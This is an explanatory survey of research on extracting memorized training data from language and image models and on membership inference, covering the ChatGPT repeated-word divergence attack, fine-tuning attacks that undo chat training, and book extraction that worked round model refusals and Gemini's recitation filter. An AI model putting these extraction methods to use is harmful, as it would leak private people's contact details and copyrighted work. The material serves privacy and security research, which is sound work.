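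*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports hundreds of passages of training text that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce word for word. Many researchers had thought that only overfitted models memorize, meaning models that do much better on their training data than on new text. GPT-2 was barely overfitted, since its average error was only about 10% lower on training text than on other text. But that average covered 40 gigabytes of text, so a few memorized passages had little effect on it.

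Repetition makes memorization much more likely. One web page in GPT-2's training data listed addresses of Reddit discussions, some of them many times over. Each address contained random characters that a model couldn't guess. Carlini and colleagues gave three sizes of GPT-2 the part that all the addresses shared and generated 10,000 continuations from each model. If an address did not turn up, they supplied its six random characters as a hint and searched more thoroughly for the rest. These are some of the results:

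| Times the address appears | 1.5 billion parameters | 345 million | 117 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | recovered | recovered | with hint |
| 113 | recovered | recovered | no |
| 76 | recovered | with hint | no |
| 72 | recovered | no | no |
| 33 | recovered | no | no |
| 17 | no | no | no |

The table also shows the effect of model size, which Nasr and colleagues later measured on newer models. They generated a billion tokens with each of two versions of Meta's LLaMA. Passages copied from the web made up 0.29% of the tokens from the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.79% from the version with 65 billion. Models trained for longer also tend to memorize more.

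### Six hundred passages from GPT-2

OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, but Carlini and colleagues used only the model's text and the probability it gave each token, as an API that exposes probabilities would return. They generated 200,000 texts with each of three methods: starting from an empty prompt, starting from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the first few words, and continuing short snippets from web pages. They ranked the texts with six membership inference tests and picked 100 high-ranking texts from each of the 18 combinations of method and test.

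The researchers searched the web for all 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. Of these, 604 contained memorized text. The best combination, which used web snippets as openings, produced memorized text in 67 of its 100 candidates.

Most of the recovered text was harmless, such as news, error logs and software licences. But 16 passages contained the contact details of private individuals, and one gave a person's name, address, email, and phone and fax numbers. The model had also memorized the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in only one training document. Some passages were no longer on the websites they had come from. The researchers could often extend the passages they found, and in one case they recovered a 1,450-line source code file.

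Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how much memorized text a model reproduces. Given the prompt "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of pi. Given "pi is 3.14159", it produced the first 799. A failed attempt to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized it.

Nasr and colleagues later estimated that the 604 passages made up about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Checking candidates by hand was the slowest step, so the real total could have been far higher.

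### Ten thousand passages from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues automated the checking by combining four public training sets into nine terabytes of web text and building a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A computer can find a passage by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 43 steps for nine trillion positions. Building the array and running all the study's searches took three weeks on one 176-core machine.

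At first, ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. The team asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, to repeat random snippets of web text and then continue them. Only 0.02% of the output matched the index, a smaller share than for a far weaker open model with 1.3 billion parameters. ChatGPT usually repeated the snippet and then offered to help instead of continuing it.

The team got very different results by asking the model to repeat a single word forever. It did so a few hundred times and then "diverged", producing text unrelated to the request. Much of this was nonsense, but some was training data. The model emitted memorized text about 150 times as often as before. The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), reports that more than 5% of the output was copied text in the strongest configuration.

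Divergence happened only with words that are a single token to the model. In a related model whose probabilities were available, the chance of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, that chance stayed above 99% even after thousands of repetitions. Repeating "company" produced training data over 100 times as often as repeating "know".

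Nasr and colleagues have a tentative explanation. During training, developers join many documents into one long text, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. A long run of one token may similarly make the model ignore the conversation and start a new document. In LLaMA 7B, the internal signals for a repeated token came to resemble those for the marker. But LLaMA did not emit training data when it diverged, so this can't be the whole explanation.

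The team spent $200 on queries and recovered over 10,000 distinct passages of training text, the longest more than 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, all of Poe's "The Raven", abstracts of scientific papers, code and a bitcoin address. The team checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained memorized ones, such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones.

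These figures probably understate the leak. The team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, while the index had matched only 70. More than 93% of the recovered passages appeared just once in the outputs, which suggests that further queries would mostly have produced new ones. The researchers estimated, by comparison with GPT-Neo, that an attacker with a larger budget could extract around a gigabyte of training text.

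An attacker would have trouble choosing what to extract, because the method yields whatever the model happens to emit. It therefore works for gathering personal details in bulk but not for looking up a particular person.

### What OpenAI changed

The researchers noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, realised what it meant on 31 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. By then, according to *Bye Bye Bye*, a write-up by Dropbox's security researchers, OpenAI had begun to filter prompts with a single repeated token. In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had started to flag such requests.

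In a blog post, Nasr and colleagues compare filtering out repeated words to patching an exploit without fixing the vulnerability. The filter blocks one way to extract the memorized text, but the text is still in the model's weights. The repetition trick didn't work on the other commercial models they tried, but other tricks might.

Researchers took the 1,000 longest training passages that ChatGPT had revealed and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%. Both models had memorized the passages, but chat training had taught ChatGPT to respond to a message instead of continuing a document. A company that tested only the finished chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

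### Bringing memorized text back with fine-tuning

Chat training is much shorter than the training on raw text that precedes it, and further training can undo it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, adds a second attack that uses the fine-tuning services companies sell. This attack trains the model to continue text as it did before chat training, which makes the older extraction methods work again. Together, the two attacks recovered thousands of passages of training text from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

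Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorized text even when the task looks innocent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a writing assistant might, and then gave them summaries of scenes from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels made the models reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on one book, but machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning on text from the original training data reactivates what the model memorized during that training.

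A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes the point most clearly, because Meta published the model both before and after its chat training. The figures below give the share of a book's words that the team recovered:

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of words recovered |
|---|---|
| Before chat training | up to 92.0% |
| After chat training | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

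Liu and colleagues counted every run of five or more matching words and combined 100 attempts at each scene, so these percentages need careful interpretation. GPT-4o scored 7.4% on average without fine-tuning. The three models fine-tuned on Murakami averaged 48.5% on other authors' books, but more than three-quarters of those words came from runs of only five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6% of the recovered words, or less than 3% of a typical book. The result is much stronger for a few famous titles, such as *Coraline*, where runs of that length covered 69% of the book with GPT-4o.

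The experiment is useful as evidence of what the weights contain, but the method is of little use for stealing a book. The researchers used GPT-4o to help write the summaries from the books themselves, so an attacker would need a copy first. Extracting an 80,000-word novel in 400-word scenes would also take 20,000 answers.

OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, which makes such attacks harder, but anyone with enough computing power can still fine-tune an open model such as DeepSeek-V3.1.

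### Whole books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long stretches of books without fine-tuning. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for an exact continuation. If the reply was close enough, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model refused or reached the end, or until they had used a set number of queries.

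Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many variations of the request. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The table shows the best run for each model on that book. The costs include only the requests to continue.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
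|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used a much stricter measure than Liu's. They joined matching stretches separated by no more than a few words, discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, and counted only text in the same order as in the book. GPT-4.1's low score of 4% still comes to about 3,200 words. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue, so its score may reflect its refusals more than how much it had memorized.

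Harry Potter was an unusually good target. The team mostly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorized by a Llama model, and in most of the experiments they still recovered 10% or less. They extracted more than 94% of four books from Claude: the Harry Potter volume, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright in the United States. They recovered nothing of one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, from any model. They also recovered nothing of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, as one would expect if the method measures memory. The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank how much each would leak under the same conditions.

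In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues similarly found that the models tended to reproduce more of a book if it had more ratings on the website Goodreads (a correlation of 0.70). Popular books have more copies and quotations online, so their text probably occurs more often in the training data.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the method on 9 September 2025. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat website. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Extracting an imperfect copy of the novel from Claude cost $120, more than the price of the book, so the results matter less to readers than to authors and publishers, who have been trying to prove in court that the models contain their work.

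### What courts made of reproduced text

AI companies have long denied that their models contain copies of their training data. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models store only numbers, and Google made a similar statement. Courts have since disagreed about whether a model that stores only numbers can still contain copies.

In 2025, American judges held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on books could be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their books. Ahmed's team ran its experiments after these rulings, in the summer of 2025, so neither judge had such evidence.

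In November 2025, two European courts differed on whether a generative model can itself be an infringing copy of its training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store its training pictures. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court held that both the text memorized in the model and the text it reproduces can be infringing copies. The Munich ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

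The Munich court's view could have wide effects because copyright law applies country by country. Liu and colleagues argue that if a model contains copies, its developer could be liable wherever it distributes the model, even if it trained the model somewhere more permissive. They also think weak safeguards could hurt a fair use defence in the United States. When Google won its case over scanned books in 2015, the court was impressed by how well Google protected the scans and left open the possibility of a different result if the scans had been easy to steal.

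How hard it is to extract the text may therefore matter in court. A company can argue that nobody would make 5,179 attempts to get one chapter, or fine-tune a model on summaries of a book they already own. That argument is harder to make for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which produced most of a novel for under $10 after a plain request.

### Pictures from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Most image generators of the early 2020s were diffusion models. A developer adds random noise to training pictures and trains the model to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's caption. Each request starts from different noise, so the same caption normally gives different pictures.

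If a diffusion model has memorized a picture, many starting points lead to the same result. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used this to spot memorized pictures. They generated 500 pictures for each caption and looked for a group of at least ten that were all nearly identical to one another. Comparing whole pictures kept matching unrelated images with the same plain background, so they split each picture into 16 tiles and compared the tiles that differed most.

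"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested Stable Diffusion with the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. The researchers generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total, and compared those most likely to be copies with the originals. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance from the original was at most 0.15, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. They found 94 copies by this measure, and checking by eye brought the total to 109.

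The attack recovered one copy for every 1.6 million pictures generated, or one for every 3,200 captions, even though the team had picked the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. However, the 50 most suspicious candidates were all real copies. Of the copied pictures, 58% showed a recognisable person, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

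Google's Imagen, a larger model that was not open to the public, reproduced training pictures at a higher rate than Stable Diffusion. The team recovered 23 pictures using the captions of Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated ones, or one for every 22,000 generated. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of duplicates. In a fairer test, which used pictures unlike anything else in the training data, Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Nasr and colleagues attribute Imagen's higher rate to its greater size, longer training and smaller training set.

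The attacker in this study knew which captions to use, because Stable Diffusion's training set is public and the researchers had access to Imagen's. Customers of a closed service would have to guess. The attack also used a huge number of generations, but *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) matched it with several orders of magnitude less computation and also extracted pictures from Midjourney v4, a commercial service.

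### Removing duplicates

Models mostly memorize what they see often, so developers can reduce memorization by deleting repeated material before training. This takes little compute compared with training and does not make the model slower to use. How well it works depends on what the developer counts as a duplicate. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but this left in a page that listed one Reddit address 359 times.

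Pythia, a family of open models, allows a direct comparison because its developers trained versions with and without duplicate removal. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues generated a billion tokens with each:

| Pythia model | Share of tokens memorized | Distinct memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| 1.4 billion, duplicates removed | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
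| 6.9 billion, duplicates removed | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

In this test, the cleaned models leaked slightly more. The researchers projected that with many more queries, the cleaned models would leak slightly less or about the same amount. They think the cleaning was too coarse, since it left repeated passages within otherwise different documents.

Removing duplicates worked slightly better for images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues removed 5,275 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and trained a new diffusion model on the rest. Out of about a million generated pictures, the number of memorized ones fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The researchers expected a larger benefit for models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more on repetition in the training data. Webster still found copies in the output of newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Many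 were what he calls template verbatims, in which most of a picture is copied but part of it varies, so an ordinary comparison can miss them.

### Filtering the output

A company can also let the model memorize text but block copied passages from its output, as Google does with Gemini. When a reply matches a protected work too closely, the API returns an empty response with a code for "recitation". Liu and colleagues received such responses for works including *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*, and the blocking lowered some of Gemini's scores in their tests.

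Ahmed and colleagues got past the filter and recovered 76.8% of the Harry Potter book from Gemini after changing their settings and requests. They also had to adjust the length of each reply to avoid filters on other models. A filter that checks one reply at a time can let through many short extracts that add up to a book. It could keep a running total of the extracts sent to each customer, but an attacker could then use several accounts.

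To catch copied text, the company also needs something to compare it with. The suffix array for nine terabytes of text took up 45 terabytes, and the company would have to search it for every reply. Covering only famous books would save space but miss the private phone numbers that ChatGPT revealed. Liu and colleagues infer from Gemini's filter that Google keeps copies of the books to recognise them, which they see as a legal problem, though Google could perhaps use digital fingerprints of the text instead. A strict filter also hinders honest customers who want a standard software licence or a poem that is long out of copyright.

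### Differential privacy

Only differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller ε is, the stronger the guarantee. (Practical versions allow a tiny extra chance of failure.)

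Suppose a model that has never seen your ten-digit phone number has a one in ten billion chance of printing it. If your number is on one web page, the page counts as one record, and ε is 1, then training on that page can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in ten billion, so an attacker learns practically nothing. If ε is 50, the limit is 5 × 10^21 times the original chance, which is above 100% and so has no effect.

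Developers usually get this guarantee by capping the effect that any single example can have on the weights at each training step, then adding random noise to hide what remains. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020 that this slows training and makes the model less accurate, especially on rare facts and phrases, which are hard to distinguish from the secrets the method is meant to protect. OpenAI and Google did not use the method in their leading language models of the time, including GPT-3 and T5.

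Differentially private training did even more damage to diffusion models. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 in 2023, and training failed every time, even with ε around 50. Either capping the examples' effects or adding noise was enough by itself to make training fail. Other researchers had trained small diffusion models this way without much loss of quality, so the failure may not be inevitable, but it shows that the method was far from ready to protect a large commercial image generator.

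As Carlini and colleagues also pointed out, the guarantee covers one record, but the same phone number may be on many web pages. If it is on k pages, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε). In the example with ε = 1, ten copies raise the limit to about 2 in a million, which is still safe. Twenty copies raise it to about 5%, and with 24 the guarantee no longer rules anything out. A developer could treat all of one person's data as a single record, but pages collected from the open web are rarely labeled with whose data they contain.

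## Telling whether a person's record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. The answer can reveal something private even if the attacker learns nothing new about the record's contents. Suppose a clinic trains a model to choose drug doses for people with HIV. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has HIV.

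*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first attack on machine learning models that infers whether a record was in the training data. The paper distinguishes this from what a model reveals about everybody. For example, if a model links a visible trait to a genetic disease, anyone can apply that link to people who never gave their data, and leaving particular people out of the training data wouldn't prevent it. Membership inference measures only the extra risk a person takes by letting a developer use their record.

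Their test with the most sensitive data used public records of 67,330 hospital stays in Texas. The records included each patient's age, sex and race, along with diagnoses such as schizophrenia and causes of injury such as drug misuse. The team gave 10,000 of the records to Google's prediction service, which trained a model to predict which of 100 common procedures was a patient's main one.

### Shadow models

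Models tend to be more confident about records from their own training data. An outsider doesn't know how much more confident, so Shokri and colleagues built examples where they knew which records had been used. They trained several "shadow" models to imitate the target, using similar data and the same commercial service. They then queried each shadow model with records it had trained on and an equal number it had not, and labelled the replies "in" or "out". They trained another classifier on these labelled replies to tell the two groups apart. The attacker gives this classifier the target's reply to a person's record, and it predicts whether the record was in the target's training data.

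The shadow models need records that resemble the target's training data. An attacker who has none can start from a random record, change a few features at a time, and keep the changes that make the target more confident. This took 156 queries per record on average. Making 30,000 records took about 4.7 million queries, which would cost $2,300 at Google's minimum price.

The table shows results for models that Google's service trained. Half the candidate records were in the training data, so guessing would give a precision of 50% (the share of records the attack says were in the training data that actually were).

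| Model's task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on other data | Attack's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping style, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping style, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shopping style, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital procedure, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The attack worked best against overfitted models. It also worked better when the model had more classes, because each reply then contains more numbers. About a third of the records it identified as training data for the hospital model were not, but the risk varied between patients, and precision was above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

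Overfitting does not fully explain how well the attack works. On the 100-class shopping task, Amazon's default model was more overfitted than Google's, but the attack's median precision across the classes was 74% on Amazon's model and 94% on Google's.

Hiding the scores and returning only the label helped partly. On models the team trained itself, this cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66% for the shopping model and from 83% to 73% for the hospital-stay model. Labels still reveal membership because a model makes different mistakes on members and non-members. Regularisation, which discourages large weights during training, was a better defence. A moderate amount raised the shopping model's accuracy from 66% to 72% and cut the attack's accuracy to 77%. A much larger amount reduced the attack to near chance but also made the model less accurate.

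### The likelihood-ratio attack

An attack can be right more often than chance and still be unable to identify training records reliably. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with the simplest attack, which labels a record as training data if the model gives the right answer for it with high confidence. Against a classifier of small photographs from CIFAR-10, the attack was right about 60% of the time, but it was good only at recognising photographs that were not in the training data. Of the 1% it rated most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were.

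High confidence is weak evidence because some pictures are easy for any model. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, therefore asks how models behave on that particular picture with and without having trained on it. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the picture in their training data. For each model, the attacker takes the confidence p in the right answer and applies the formula that earlier undid logistic regression:

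φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The resulting values roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean μ and a standard deviation σ are enough to describe each half. The attacker then queries the target, computes its φ, and divides the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N is the height of the normal curve with the given mean and variance. A large Λ means the target behaves like the models trained on the picture. If the two curves are correct, no other test of φ finds more members at the same rate of false alarms.

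Suppose the target is 98% confident about each of two pictures, so φ = 3.89 for both, and every σ is 1:

| Picture | μ_in | μ_out | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 4 | 1 | 65 |
| Easy | 4.5 | 4 | 0.84 |

The target model probably trained on the unusual picture, because models that didn't are rarely so confident about it. The same confidence about the easy picture is slightly more typical of a model that didn't train on it.

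LiRA's advantage is clearest when the attacker can tolerate very few false alarms. In the table, "members found" is the share of members that each attack detected while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members as members. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of pictures with 100 classes.

| Attack | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
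| High confidence | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shokri's shadow models | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

The team trained 256 shadow models at six minutes each, which took about 26 hours in all. A version that needs less computation trains shadow models only on data without the target record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing whom to investigate. It found at most a fifth fewer of the records that were in the training data.

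LiRA is still widely regarded as the best black-box attack at very low false-alarm rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). It also found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss (its average error) on new data to its loss on training data, so the model's owner can use this ratio to estimate the risk without running the attack.

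### Why false alarms matter most

Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should report how many training-set members an attack finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. They compared two imaginary attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty, exposing them, and guesses about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody, which is too close to chance to expose anyone.

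False alarms matter even more when few of the candidates are members. If p is the share of candidates who are members, TPR the share of members the attack detects and FPR the share of non-members it wrongly accuses, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 1% are members, and detects 10% of those members, or 100 people. How far anyone can trust the accusations depends on the false-positive rate:

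| False-positive rate | People wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 99% |

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half the records the attack labels as members are members. The same attack would be 99% precise in a typical experiment, where half the candidates are members.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, March 2026) covers 13 well-known black-box attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and data set. The review recalculated published results on the assumption that 10% of candidate records were in the training data. LiRA's precision on shopping records, for example, fell from 97.6% to 82%. Only 16 of the 61 combinations reached the 95% precision that the review required.

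The reviewers also asked whether the target models resembled models a company would deploy. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, 27 used a model that was more than ten percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Of the 50 models they could compare with the best available, 38 were more than 5% less accurate. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation by the review's scale. No attack met all the conditions, and Jebreel and colleagues concluded that membership inference is a weak threat that rarely justifies defences that make a model less accurate.

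Their test of how much computation an attack needs is strict because it counts the extra models, not how long they take to train. LiRA fails it even on CIFAR-10, where the extra models took about a day to train. The criticism of the target models is harder to answer. LiRA's CIFAR-10 target classified 90% of new pictures correctly, while the best models get 99.5%.

The review also describes what it calls a membership paradox. If the training data cover a whole population, everyone already knows who is in them. If they cover only a sample, someone outside it may share the details the attacker knows, so the person the attacker identifies can plausibly deny that the record is theirs. This denial is more plausible for a short record, such as an age and a postcode, than for a hospital record with thousands of features, which few other people would match. However, an attacker who has such a hospital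 record already knows most of the patient's secrets. The HIV clinic example is an exception if the attacker's copy of the record leaves out the diagnosis, because membership would then reveal it.

### Near-chance results on language models

A developer usually trains a language model on each text about once, and few outsiders can afford to train even one imitation of a large model to use as a reference. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls an attacker with a single deployed model and no reference models the most realistic case. Such an attacker can use the probability the model gives to a text, perhaps adjusted for how easily the text compresses or for the probability another model gives it.

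In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five scores of this kind on the open Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. No score exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. The best result on Wikipedia articles was 0.579.

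Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons why membership is hard to detect. A single pass through a huge data set may leave little trace of any one text, and texts left out of training often overlap with texts that were included. In the Wikipedia articles kept out of training, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data. The attacks were also very sensitive to wording. Replacing one token of a training text with a random one was usually enough for the attacks to classify the text as new, even though the rest of it was in the training data.

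Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, but many used members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by comparing Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of the same attack on the same model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. An older model assigns low probability to an article about a 2023 event whether or not anyone would have included it in training, so the attack was partly detecting the articles' dates. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes another team's finding that, on such test sets, a classifier that only counted words separated the two groups almost perfectly without using the language model.

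### Stronger attacks and their ceiling

These attacks might have failed because they used little compute. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA on them (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Most attacks used 128 reference models. The target models were trained for one pass over an amount of web text suited to their size.

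LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed between 0.547 and 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Training one model on its data ten times made more difference, raising the AUC from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. The attack's limited success therefore seems to come mainly from how developers train language models.

LiRA was often wrong even about the texts it scored as most likely to be in the training data. In an experiment where half the candidate texts were in one model's training data, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were. If only 1% of candidates had been in the training data, about 2.4% of texts with scores that high would be. Retraining the model on the same data in a different order could also change how LiRA classified a given text.

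The largest of these models was far smaller than today's commercial ones. When Hayes and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, larger models leaked more, so the limit on attack success could be higher for a very large model trained on repeated text. Outsiders would still struggle to exploit this because the attacks need the probability of a text the attacker supplies. Commercial APIs that return logprobs generally give them only for text the model writes.

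Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, responded to the negative results by testing many documents together. A signal too faint to detect in one paragraph can add up over thousands. For example, if being in the training data raises a paragraph's score by a tenth of the usual variation between paragraphs, averaging 2,500 independent paragraphs reduces that variation fiftyfold. The difference is then five times as large as the remaining variation. This could help a newspaper with a large archive, but not someone asking about a single medical record.

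### Do membership scores help extraction?

The researchers who extracted text from GPT-2 in 2020 used membership tests to pick out likely training passages from its output. Later results suggest that membership tests and extraction measure different things, since a text can measurably shift a model's probabilities without the model being able to recite it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training examples that LiRA had correctly identified, and found that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

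In December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether membership scores, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, help extract that data. They gave the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training passages and generated 20 continuations per passage. Choosing the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability gave the exact text for 50.8% of passages. Choosing with the best membership score raised this to 51.0%.

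The scores were more useful for judging whether the chosen continuation was correct. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong continuations, plain probability identified 37.2% of the right ones and the best membership score 40.9%. That is a modest gain for an attacker deciding which of several hundred recovered phone numbers to trust.

### Can a test prove that a company used someone's data?

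Writers and publishers suing AI companies want to use membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that they can't. A convincing accusation needs a known false-positive rate, and estimating that rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the disputed text. Nobody outside the company can retrain the model without that text to find out. Comparing the text with others doesn't solve the problem, because texts from after the training cutoff differ in date and subject, and an author's unpublished drafts are less polished.

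Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the books.

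This objection also applies to testing many documents together. Averaging their scores removes random noise, but if other websites quote and discuss a newspaper's articles, this may make every article's score too high.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that attacks often misclassify non-members as members when the non-members closely resemble a real member. An accused company could point this out in court. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) similarly concludes that a high score can't prove that a developer used one exact record, because a near-copy could have caused the score.

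Membership can be defined more loosely to include close paraphrases of training texts. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, found that tests remain unreliable under this definition, because someone who can tamper with the training data can push the tests' accuracy on a chosen text well below chance. A developer can also contest a correct claim that a record was used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to forge a training log in which the same model appears to have been trained without that record.

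Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. Long passages that the model reproduces word for word are one, since chance could hardly account for them. Another is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the owner's text that a model picks up in training and repeats in its own writing. The third is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a document before publishing it. Suppose a publisher picks one string at random from 1,000 possibilities. If the model never saw it, and nobody else copied it, the chosen string is no more likely than any other to rank among the ten that the model finds most probable. The chance of a false accusation is therefore at most

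k / n = 10 / 1,000 = 1%

where k is the rank the publisher requires and n is the number of possible strings.

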